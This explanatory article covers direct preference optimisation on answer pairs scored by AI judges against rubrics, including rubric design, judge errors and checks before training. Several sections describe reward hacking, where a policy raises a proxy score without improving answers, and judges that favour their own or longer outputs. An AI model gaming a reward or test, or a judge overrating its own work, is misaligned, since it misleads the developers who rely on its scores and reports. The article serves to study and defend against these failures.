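# Direct preference optimisation on rubric-scored pairs, and how models game an AI-derived score

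## Training a model on pairs that another model has scored

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts a language model after its main training. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which answer is better. People can supply the labels, but a large data set needs hundreds of thousands of them, and many developers now use a second AI model instead. This model scores every answer against a written list of criteria, and the answer with the higher score in each pair is labelled as better.

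Training of this kind usually raises the score, but the answers may not improve, because a model can also learn habits that raise the score without helping the reader. Much of the difficulty of the method is telling whether a higher score comes from better answers or from these habits.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and it writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then on example answers, which they call supervised fine-tuning. DPO comes after both stages and builds on them. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) tried DPO without supervised fine-tuning in *Zephyr*, and the model learned nothing useful from the pairs.

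### One prompt from start to finish

In this example, a developer is training a model, called the **policy**, that often ignores part of a detailed request. One prompt asks it to explain to a ten-year-old, in fewer than 80 words, why the sky is blue. The prompt and the scores below are invented, but the steps are a simplified version of those in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025).

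First, the policy answers the same prompt more than once. The answers differ because each word is chosen partly at random. Two answers are enough to make a pair, though some projects generate four or eight and choose from those. Pairs whose answers both come from the policy are called **on-policy pairs**. A developer can also use answers from other models, which may write better than the policy, but one answer in such a pair may score lower because of a mistake that the policy never makes.

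Next comes the scoring. A **rubric** is a written list of criteria for judging an answer, often with a weight on each. The idea comes from education, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, point out. They ask that a rubric's criteria be explicit, organised, separable from one another and open to independent checking. A rubric of yes/no questions is a **checklist**, and the AI model that applies the rubric to an answer is the **judge**. For the sky prompt, the checklist and the scores might look like this:

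| Question | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the explanation correct? | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Could a ten-year-old follow it? | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Is it shorter than 80 words? | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 86 | 64 |

The judge gives a number from 0 to 100 even for a yes/no question, so an answer can earn partial credit. A small program checks the word count, because language models are poor at checking exact properties of a text. The **scorer** consists of the rubric, the judge, the program and the rule that combines the verdicts. Its output, 86 for answer A and 64 for answer B, is the **proxy score**, a number that stands in for quality. Any part of the scorer can introduce an error. For example, the judge may misread an answer, the rubric may leave out something that matters, or the weights may be wrong.

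The two answers become a **preference pair**, with A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one. DPO uses only their order, so a 22-point win counts the same as a two-point win, unless the developer has discarded pairs with close scores. The label also doesn't record that B was easier for a child to follow. Training will favour A as a whole, including any features the rubric did not cover.

Before training starts, the developer saves a frozen copy of the policy, the **reference model**. For each pair, the training program computes the probability of each answer under both models. It then adjusts the policy to increase the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's, relative to the same ratio in the reference model. Over thousands of adjustments, the policy moves away from the reference model. **KL divergence** measures how far its output distribution has moved.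 It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge.

**Beta** (β) controls how far the policy may move from the reference model, with smaller values allowing more movement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), which introduced DPO, gives two reasons for such a limit. A policy that strays too far produces answers for which the reward measure is no longer accurate, and it may also collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers.

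Training on scored pairs takes little computation by the standards of the field. It took Tunstall and colleagues two to four hours on 16 graphics processors for a model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the checklist project took about three hours on eight.

Finally, the developer tests the trained policy by giving it new prompts and comparing its answers with those from before training. If the same rubric and judge grade this test, the result is another proxy score, and any fault in the scorer affects it just as it affected the training pairs. A careful test therefore also uses a **reference measure**, a more trusted measure of quality that played no part in training. Human graders or an exam with an answer key can provide one. A different AI judge is a weaker choice because two judges may make the same mistakes.

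### Why a score is only a stand-in

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table. It is hard to write "clean" as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, so an engineer might instead score the robot on how few crumbs its camera detects. A robot that sweeps the crumbs onto the floor or lays a cloth over them would then get full marks.

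A rubric score is a proxy for the quality of an answer. It is useful because the two usually rise together. **Gaming**, or reward hacking, means raising the score in ways that do not raise quality. This requires no intent, because training strengthens whatever separates high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. For example, suppose the judge tends to mark confident explanations as more correct than hesitant ones. If confident answers win enough pairs, the policy will grow more confident, whether or not it is right more often. In early runs of the checklist project, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer the user had asked for.

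**Over-optimisation** means training past the point where quality peaks, while the proxy score or the training objective still improves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) connects it with Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Early in training, the average answer may get better even as the model learns a bad habit that games the score. Later, the habit may do more harm than the improvement does good. The score can rise in both periods, so a rising score doesn't show whether quality is still improving.

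### Scoring before training, or during it

In DPO, the scoring ends before the training starts. The developer builds a fixed set of pairs and trains the policy on it, and the policy writes no new answers for the judge to grade during training. Chen and colleagues class this as offline training, in which the rubric affects the policy only through the choice of pairs.

In **online reinforcement learning**, the policy answers a prompt, the scorer grades the answers, and the training program adjusts the policy before it answers the next prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used version called **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation), in which the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt and each is compared with the rest of the group. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the calculation as each answer's score minus the group's average, divided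 by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If four answers to the sky prompt score 86, 70, 64 and 60, the average is 70 and the standard deviation is about 9.9, so the results are roughly +1.6, 0, −0.6 and −1.0. The policy becomes more likely to write answers like the first and less likely to write answers like the last two.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a scorer used for both DPO and GRPO. For DPO, the developers sampled eight answers to each prompt, scored each answer twice, and paired the best with the worst. For GRPO, they wrote one rubric for each prompt before training, and the judge graded every new answer against it during training.

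The timing of the scoring affects how gaming can arise, because every scorer gives some poor answers high marks. In online training, the policy keeps producing kinds of answer that did not exist when the developer checked the scorer, and the scorer may grade some of them far too high. If it does, the next update makes those kinds of answer more common, so more of them receive high marks and are reinforced again.

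A policy in DPO training gets no further scores, so it cannot use them to find new mistakes by the scorer. It can still learn from the mistakes already in the pairs, which it usually trains on more than once. If training pushes the policy into a bad habit that none of the pairs contains, there are also no new scores to correct it, whereas a working scorer might have given that habit low marks. New scores can therefore protect as well as mislead. Christiano and colleagues found that human feedback collected during training kept their systems from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Using fixed pairs does not guarantee that a policy will avoid over-optimisation, which the 2024 paper on scaling laws reports in DPO as well.

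### A short history

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and game-playing programs. They used the choices to train a reward model, a network that predicts which clip a person will prefer, and the robots and programs learned from its predictions. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had an AI model choose the less harmful of two answers using about ten written principles, but still used human labels for helpfulness. DPO, introduced in 2023, removed the need for a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. The same year Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, published GPT-4's scores for 255,864 answers on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written standard for each score from 1 to 5. Tunstall and colleagues applied DPO to pairs made from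 those scores to train a chat model with no human labels. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, expanded this approach to more than 270,000 pairs for their smallest model, and included answers from the model being trained as well as from other models. In 2025 *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* replaced the fixed list of qualities with questions written for each of 130,000 prompts. The model trained this way improved on all five benchmarks in the study, while other kinds of automatic feedback improved results on some and worsened them on others.

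### The method in current use

Developers still train models this way. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, October 2026) describes two Japanese language models, with 8.6 and 32.1 billion parameters. After general training, each model went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, with no reinforcement learning.

Each model answered every prompt four times. The judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored each answer to most prompts with a single whole number from 1 to 10. Its instructions named six criteria: usefulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and specificity. A separate set of safety prompts had its own instructions and a scale from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, after filters on the scores and the answers' lengths. Each model had its own set of pairs, built from its own answers, with 154,561 pairs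 for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. Liu and colleagues used the policy after supervised fine-tuning as the reference model. They set β to 0.5, five times the value in *Zephyr*, and trained on the full set of pairs twice.

This rubric is looser than a checklist. The judge writes a short justification before giving a score, but the score alone does not show which of the six criteria an answer failed. Chen and colleagues call this kind of single overall judgement holistic and treat it as a forerunner of proper rubrics.

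Liu and colleagues tested the models on benchmarks with answer keys and also had a different judge, GPT-5.4, grade the models' conversations. Both judges come from OpenAI, so they may share some preferences, a problem the answer keys avoid. On the Japanese benchmarks with answer keys, the average score was 0.307 for the group's previous flagship model, 0.590 for the smaller new model and 0.605 for the larger. These gains are large and don't depend on the scorer's judgement, but the old and new models also differ in their data and earlier training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of DPO.

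## Writing the rubric and scoring one answer

The sky example began with a finished checklist. In practice, a developer has to decide where the criteria come from, how the judge reaches a verdict on each one, and how to combine the verdicts into a single number. These decisions can change which answer wins the pair.

### One rubric for every prompt, or one for each

The simplest rubric lists qualities that any good answer should have. UltraFeedback uses four, including honesty and helpfulness. Because these apply to a poem as well as a tax question, a developer can write them once and test the wording by hand. But the judge then has to interpret each quality for the particular prompt, and may do so badly.

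*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* gives an example in which a user wanted "Hello how are you doing?" translated into Spanish. One answer was a correct translation, and the other mixed a few Spanish words with scraps of code and Chinese characters. A judge with one general rubric gave both answers 100 out of 100. With a checklist that included whether the translation was accurate and complete, the same model gave the correct translation 95.2 and the other answer 0. General rubrics don't always fail like this. In another of the project's examples, about a coordination disorder, the judge with the general rubric gave a sound answer 100 and a garbled one 0.

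In a large data set, a model has to write the separate checklist for each prompt, and nobody is likely to read them all. If the model leaves out a criterion, the judge can't apply it. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) addresses this problem by building a large pool of candidate criteria from the task's instructions and source documents, then selecting a usable subset. It identifies ranking the candidates as the main difficulty, since models can generate enough of them. In DPO, a difference between two answers on a missing criterion has no direct effect on the label, so the policy may get worse on that criterion without its score falling.

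A developer can also combine both kinds of rubric. The checklist project adds one general criterion, on directness and tone, to every prompt's list.

### Criteria from the instruction, or from sample answers

The checklist project compared two ways of writing a checklist. In the direct method, a model reads the prompt and lists what an answer must do, but this list may merely restate the prompt. In the candidate-based method, four models of 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters first answer the prompt, so that the answers vary in quality. A model with 72 billion parameters then reads the answers, lists the ways an answer could fail, and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100.

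The project's researchers graded checklists for 50 prompts by hand, and GPT-4o graded checklists for 500. The scores are percentages:

| | By hand: direct | By hand: candidate-based | GPT-4o: direct | GPT-4o: candidate-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows naturally from the prompt | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
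| One aspect per criterion | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Chosen as the better checklist | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |

The human grader and GPT-4o both preferred the candidate-based checklists overall, and policies trained with them did as well or better on three benchmarks. It is less clear why. The human grader found the largest difference in whether each criterion covered only one aspect, but GPT-4o found almost no difference there. The two graders also disagreed about which method produced more comprehensive checklists, so the evidence that sample answers help a checklist cover more comes from one grader's ratings on 50 prompts.

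*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* argues against using any sample answers to write the rubric. If the samples all meet a requirement, or all break it, comparing them gives no reason to include it as a criterion, yet a later answer may differ from them on it. The rubric writer in the paper's scorer, ReVeR, reads only the prompt. Before listing criteria, it reasons about what the user wants, which requirements are binding, what a competent reader would expect, and how an answer could look relevant and still fail. The writer is instructed to keep a criterion only if the criterion follows from the task, could be met by several quite different good answers, and would still be useful for unseen answers. Each criterion must also mark a real success or failure and must not repeat another.

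The objection is weaker against *QUBRIC* (2026). It also compares answers, a stronger one from a teacher model and a weaker one from the policy, but it instructs the rubric writer to extract the prompt's explicit constraints first and to treat content that both answers share as probably essential. The rubric can therefore include a requirement that both answers meet. There is still no obvious way for it to include an unstated requirement that both answers miss, and a mistake that both share might become a criterion.

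DPO also limits the damage because a criterion that both answers in a pair pass, or both fail, cannot decide which one wins. This matters when the answers being scored are not the ones the rubric writer saw, as in the checklist project, where most of the sample answers came from models smaller than the policy.

The ReVeR paper compared the method's rubrics with rubrics that experts had written for 542 prompts. It used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of expert criteria a rubric covers with the share of its own criteria that match an expert's. ReVeR scored 32.1 on chat prompts and 46.3 on prompts with detailed instructions. Rubric-ARM, an earlier scorer whose rubric writer learned from contrasts between answers, scored 23.6 and 34.9. The experts also worked from the instruction alone, which favours ReVeR's approach. Even so, ReVeR's rubrics covered less than a third of the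 expert criteria on chat prompts.

The developers then trained the rubric writer further, rewarding it each time its rubric ranked the answer people preferred above the other. Agreement with the experts fell to 27.0 and 38.1. Many of the criteria it dropped were plain requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, which it replaced with general qualities such as accuracy. A tie between the two answers earned no reward, and graded qualities break ties more often than yes/no rules do. On the same prompts, the scorer picked the preferred answer about as often as before. Like a policy, a rubric writer trained on a proxy can get worse at its intended task.

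*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) compares model-written and expert rubrics by changing answers to fail or pass one rubric and checking how they do on the other. When the experimenters made an answer fail the expert rubric, it also lost 40 to 65% of the criteria it had passed in the model-written one. Improvements carried over far less. Changing answers to pass every criterion in a model-written rubric clearly raised the result on the expert rubric for only one of the three rubric-writing models, Opus-5, by 11%. For DPO, this suggests that a low score on a model-written rubric is a fairly good sign of a bad answer, but a full score is a weak sign of an excellent one. A policy could therefore keep gaining on such a rubric after an expert had stopped seeing any improvement.

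### How specific a criterion should be

A criterion can be relevant and still too vague to apply. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* measured how often five models disagreed about rules across 5,000 scenarios from real conversations. The 56 rules came from an adapted version of the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. For 20 of them, the models disagreed in more than half of the scenarios. These rules are broader than most checklist questions, but about as broad as UltraFeedback's "honesty" or "helpfulness".

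One remedy is to put the facts into the rubric, so that grading does not depend on the judge's own knowledge. *QUBRIC* instructs its rubric writer to include every detail the judge needs. For the sky prompt, "Is the explanation correct?" might become "Does the answer explain that air scatters blue light more than red?", which a weak judge can apply more reliably. But if the rubric writer gets a fact wrong, every answer with the same mistake gains marks, and a good answer that takes a different approach loses them. By contrast, ReVeR's instructions forbid putting the correct answer into the rubric unless the prompt supplies it.

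The ReVeR paper reports a case where an over-specific rubric went wrong. A user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The expert label favoured an answer that asked for the missing details. Rubric-ARM's rubric instead required the answer to multiply "the given annual amount" by the number of years, though the user had given no annual amount. Its judge chose an answer that assumed 3% interest and calculated $336,960.71, on the grounds that it at least gave a figure. The correct figure at 3% is $291,271.50. ReVeR's rubric required any calculation to be correct under its stated assumptions, and its judge marked the error.

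### One criterion at a time, or all together

A judge can score each criterion in a separate call or score them all in one. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric grading, uses separate calls by default. The judge receives one criterion and one answer, and replies "met" or "unmet", or that it cannot tell. The checklist project also scores each question separately, although its instructions are slightly inconsistent about what each score should cover. They begin with three general considerations, including directness and tone, but later tell the judge to ignore any quality that the question does not imply.

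Scoring the whole rubric in one call is cheaper than making a separate call for each criterion, because the judge reads the prompt and the answer only once. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three models both ways on 5,003 combinations of an answer and a criterion. One call per answer cost about 45% less for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 18% less for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose requests went to a different mix of hosting companies in the two runs.

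The choice of mode also changed some verdicts. Luna gave the same verdict in both modes 76% of the time, DeepSeek 77% and Gemini 88%. Some of the disagreement is ordinary randomness, so Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the whole-rubric run on a sample of answers. Changing the mode altered 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points more of the verdicts than repeating the run did. The runs in the two modes were eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could account for part of the difference. The paper's main conclusions about the judges' accuracy were the same in both modes.

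In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues found that judges are more lenient towards an answer when they check a rule as part of a larger set. In one test, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the answer said that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it checked all 57 rules taken from OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. The inconsistency grew with the number of rules in every model they tested.

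One of those models was gpt-oss-120b, the judge for LLM-jp-4. It faulted an answer that told a "buzzed" user to take the wheel from a drunker driver when it was given only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, but passed the same answer when given all 57 rules. The LLM-jp-4 rubric had only six criteria, and ReVeR's rubrics average about five, so the effect there is probably smaller. Leniency is harmless in a preference pair if it raises both scores equally, but does harm if the judge overlooks a fault that only one answer has. Liao and colleagues found that prompting the judge to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, while clearer rules and extra training for the judge did.

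Another reason to separate criteria is the **halo effect**, well known in human grading, in which a strong impression of one trait influences the scores for the others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared AI judges with human raters on the same traits in two sets of essays, measuring halo as a leftover correlation between trait scores. The AI judges showed the effect, but on these essays it was mostly weaker than in the human raters. The AI judges' median was 0.19 on the first set, where the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47, and 0.37 on the second, where the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59.

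### One verdict, or the average of many

Judges usually generate text with some randomness, as the policy does, so the same judge can score the same answer differently on another call. To reduce this noise, the checklist project sampled each score 25 times and took the mean. Averaging independent scores divides the typical error by the square root of the number of scores. If a single score is typically 10 points away from the judge's long-run average, the mean of five scores is about 4.5 points away and the mean of 25 is about 2 points away.

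Scoring the project's answers on eight H100 processors took 92 hours with 25 scores per question, 72 with ten, 40 with five and 32 with three. Even with three, scoring took about ten times as long as training the policy. Policies trained with fewer than 25 scores per question did about as well as those trained with 25 on two instruction-following benchmarks. On a third, FollowBench, their gains were less consistent, mainly for constraints on an answer's content or on the situation it describes. The project's researchers suggest that a noisy score is usually enough, but that harder and more ambiguous constraints need a steadier one.

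Averaging five judgements of each answer also raised ReVeR's agreement with human preferences from 68.1% to 73.5% across a range of tests. But averaging reduces only the random part of the error. If the judge tends to overrate confident answers, their scores will still be inflated however many judgements are averaged.

In *RUBRIC-ARROW*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) get a finer score from a single call. Their judge answers "true" or "false" for each criterion, and the score is the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false". Probabilities of 95% and 5% give a score of 0.9, while 60% and 40% give 0.2, though a plain verdict would be "true" both times. The method needs access to the judge's probabilities, and it uses the judge's confidence to measure how well the answer meets the criterion, though the two may not match.

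### Reading the answer, or running a program

Some criteria, like the sky prompt's word limit, need no judgement. A judge that checks such a criterion only by reading can get it wrong, as ReVeR's developers show. A prompt asked for a college recommendation in which the letter p appeared at least 15 times. The first answer contained 16 and the second 13. ReVeR's judge counted the p's with a program and preferred the first answer in all six runs. Rubric-ARM had almost the same criterion, but its judge only read the answers, and it preferred the second in all six of its comparisons. In one, it stated that only the second answer had enough p's.

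The two projects use programs differently. In the checklist project, a model decides in advance whether a program could check a criterion exactly. It writes one only if it is certain, and is instructed to decline 95% of the time. The program's result counts as 0 or 100, and the scorer averages it with the judge's score. If an answer breaks the word limit but the judge misreads it and gives it 90 on that criterion, the averaged score is still 45.

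While grading, ReVeR's judge decides which criteria need a program, writes the code, and bases its verdict on the output. It can run up to three programs, so it can repair one that fails. In the examples the judge learned from, 29% of the programs crashed or ran out of time. If the judge still lacks evidence that an answer meets a hard rule, the answer fails that rule.

A program can also run without errors but fail to check what matters. In the Spanish example, the checklist project's program scored the garbled answer 100, the same as the correct translation. Only the judge, reading the text, detected that it made no sense.

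### Combining the verdicts

The usual rule is a weighted average. If the weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, and the scores are a₁, a₂ and so on, the result is:

S = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Jiang and colleagues start from this formula with yes/no verdicts, where each score is 1 or 0. Many answers then tie, because any two that pass the same criteria get the same result, even if one is much better. They replace the verdicts with differences in probability to separate such answers.

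An average lets an answer make up for a serious fault with smaller merits. Take two answers to a prompt with three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Second | 80 | 70 | 95 |
| Third | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Weighted average | | 75.5 | 78.2 |

Answer A's total is (9,000 + 5,600 + 2,000) / 220, or about 75.5, and answer B's is (6,000 + 7,600 + 3,600) / 220, or about 78.2. B scores higher overall even though it is 30 points worse on the criterion with the largest weight. If that criterion measures accuracy and the others measure style, training on this pair pushes the policy towards answers that are better written but less accurate.

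*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* avoids this by dividing the criteria into two types. A **hard rule** is a requirement that an acceptable answer must meet, and it scores 1 or 0. A **principle** is a quality that an answer can have to a greater or lesser degree, and it scores from 0 to 100. The formula has no weights:

S = (hard rules passed) + (sum of the principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

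Dividing by 101 instead of 100 keeps the second part below 1, so even perfect scores on every principle cannot make up for one broken hard rule. Suppose the first criterion in the table is a hard rule that A passes and B fails. A now scores 1 + (70 + 50) / 202 = 1.59 and B scores 0 + (95 + 90) / 202 = 0.92, so A wins.

The drawback is that every hard rule counts the same. In the college example, both answers failed the main request because neither named a college. The one with 16 p's still won by 3.10 to 2.00 because it passed the letter count. An answer that named a suitable college but contained only 13 p's would also have passed three of the four hard rules. The choice between that answer and the one with 16 p's would then have depended on the rubric's single principle, which was whether the text read coherently.

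In ReVeR's tests on human preferences, 41 to 42% of pairs tied on hard rules, so the principle scores decided them. Those scores favoured the preferred answer only 58 to 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Hard rules were more reliable, but a mistake on one of them can change which answer wins. If the judge wrongly fails answer A on the first criterion in the table, A's score drops from 1.59 to 0.59 and B wins the pair.

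## Checking the scorer before training on its scores

A single wrong verdict can change which answer wins a pair, and DPO's labels stay fixed once training starts. A developer therefore needs to know beforehand how often the scorer is wrong, and in which direction. The basic test is to have people or a panel of stronger models grade a sample of answers against the same rubric, then compare their verdicts with the scorer's. The sample should come from the policy the developer is about to train, because a scorer that grades another model's answers well may misjudge that policy's answers.

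### Errors on each criterion

A judge can make two kinds of error on a yes/no criterion. A **false positive** passes an answer that fails the criterion, and a **false negative** fails an answer that meets it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, counted both for seven candidate judges. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, and each candidate graded the answers against a rubric for that prompt. The trusted verdict was the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The figures are percentages of all verdicts:

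| Judge | False positives: medical | False positives: science | False negatives: medical | False negatives: science | Agreement: medical | Agreement: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 91.0 | 90.4 |
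| GPT-5-nano | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 89.4 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 82.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 61.9 | 67.5 |

Choosing a judge by agreement alone can lead to the wrong choice. On the medical prompts, GPT-5-mini agreed with the panel slightly more often than gpt-oss-20b did, but it made about 50% more false positives. If false positives do more harm than false negatives, gpt-oss-20b is the better choice.

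The percentages also understate the proportion of failures that a judge passes, because they are shares of all criteria, including those the answers met. If the answers failed 70% of the medical criteria, Qwen3-30B-A3B's 37.1% would mean that it passed more than half of those failures, and gpt-oss-120b's 4.8% would mean that it passed about 7% of them. A judge that failed every answer on every criterion would then agree with the panel 70% of the time, more often than Qwen3-30B-A3B did. The error rate is therefore worth calculating separately for the criteria that answers met and the ones they failed.

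A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If a judge makes ten false positives in 200 verdicts, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%.

The panel stands in for human judges. Each member matched the majority of the other two on 95 to 97% of verdicts. To see how well the members matched people, Mahmoud and colleagues used about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field, on answers from older GPT-4 models. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 on passes and its F1 on failures, so a judge cannot score well by passing everything. On the medical answers, the panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, gpt-oss-120b 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini 76.3.

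By this measure, gpt-oss-120b was as close to the experts as the panel was, and GPT-4o-mini was only about four points behind. The two comparisons use different answers and measures, so the gaps can't be compared directly. But a judge's agreement with a panel of leading models may partly reflect habits that such models share, so a developer who can afford some expert verdicts should collect them.

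### Why false positives matter most

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* cites earlier evidence that false positives often harm reinforcement learning more than false negatives do. The reason is easiest to see when the judge repeats the same mistake. Suppose a criterion for the sky prompt asks whether the answer explains that air scatters blue light more than red, but the judge passes any answer that mentions sunlight and air. Because a vague answer then earns the same credit as a full explanation, the scores on this criterion don't push the policy towards the full explanation, which is harder to write.

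Suppose the judge accepts the explanation only in plain wording and fails correct answers that use technical terms. The policy will learn to use plain wording, but it still has to give the explanation to earn credit. This false negative limits how the policy can earn credit, whereas a false positive can let it earn credit without doing the task.

The difference in harm between false positives and false negatives is smaller in DPO. If one answer in a pair meets the criterion and the other fails it, either error gives them the same score on that criterion, and the remaining criteria decide the winner. When a developer pairs the highest-scoring of several answers with the lowest-scoring, a false positive can put a bad answer on the chosen side, and a false negative can put a good one on the rejected side. False positives are more dangerous than false negatives mainly in online training, where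 the policy can find an answer that wrongly earns credit and produce more like it. In the online runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the share of wrongly given credit grew when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

Those runs also show what to look for. GPT-5.4 described the cause of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, which the project then grouped into three patterns:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some of them.
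- In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer had left unstated.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related but different claim, or an answer that was merely on the right topic.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but in almost the same proportions. A developer could write a few test answers for each pattern, such as one that meets only half of a two-part requirement, and see whether the judge passes them.

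### The order and length of answers

A judge that compares two answers side by side may favour one because of its position. The usual test is to run every comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) does this for its side-by-side comparisons and records a tie if the two runs disagree on the winner. A scorer that grades each answer separately, as ReVeR does, avoids the problem.

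A judge can prefer the same answer in both orders and still be wrong. In the college example, Rubric-ARM's judge miscounted the p's and preferred the wrong answer both times. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* reports that only the judge's reasons changed. In one order it counted enough p's in that answer, and in the other it counted too few in both answers but rated that one as closer to the requirement.

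Length is harder to test, because a longer answer may be better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then judged all eight answers to each question, scoring them from 0 to 5 on criteria such as accuracy and completeness and ranking them from best to worst. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 0.59 points in score and 1.31 places in rank, after controlling for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared in the list.

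Some of that gain may be deserved, since longer answers tend to be more complete. A review by doctors might settle the question, but it is unfinished. A more direct test is to lengthen an answer without improving it. Ansari and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, in which long answers still scored highly when paired with unrelated questions.

### Favour shown to a judge's own answers

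A judge may also show **self-preference**, which means overrating answers that it or a model from the same family wrote. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer cannot measure this, because the answer may deserve to win. In the medical experiment, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the judges as a group also ranked its answers first by a wide margin.

Ansari and colleagues therefore compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

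self-preference = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the judge that wrote it)

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the judge that wrote it ranks it third, the shift is +2. The average shift across all the judges was +1.22, out of a possible seven places. On average, every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, with shifts from +0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The shift for answers from the same model family was similar, at +1.27, but that figure includes each judge's own answers.

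Hiding the models' names and giving the judges a rubric made little difference to the judges' preference for their own answers in the rankings. Revealing the names on 200 of the questions slightly reduced the effect, from +1.24 to +1.15, and removing the rubric on another sample gave +1.26. The rubric scores also showed a different pattern from the ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. A developer who builds pairs from scores therefore needs to test the scores themselves, and to compare how a judge scores its own answers with how it scores other models' answers, since some judges are strict with all of them.

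Judges can favour their own outputs even when the criteria are yes/no questions with exact answers. Pombal and colleagues turned the hidden tests for 177 programming problems into criteria and asked 12 judge models, without running the code, whether each program would pass. GPT-5 was the most accurate, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it wrongly passed its own failing programs at about 20 times the rate it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this bias.

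The effect was much weaker on IFEval, a set of prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. Most judges had ratios slightly above 1, but only two results were statistically significant. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100 and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11, while the two Llama judges showed no clear self-preference. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were among the most vulnerable. Criteria that the judges often disagreed on were also more prone to self-preference, so a developer can use disagreement to choose which criteria to check by hand.

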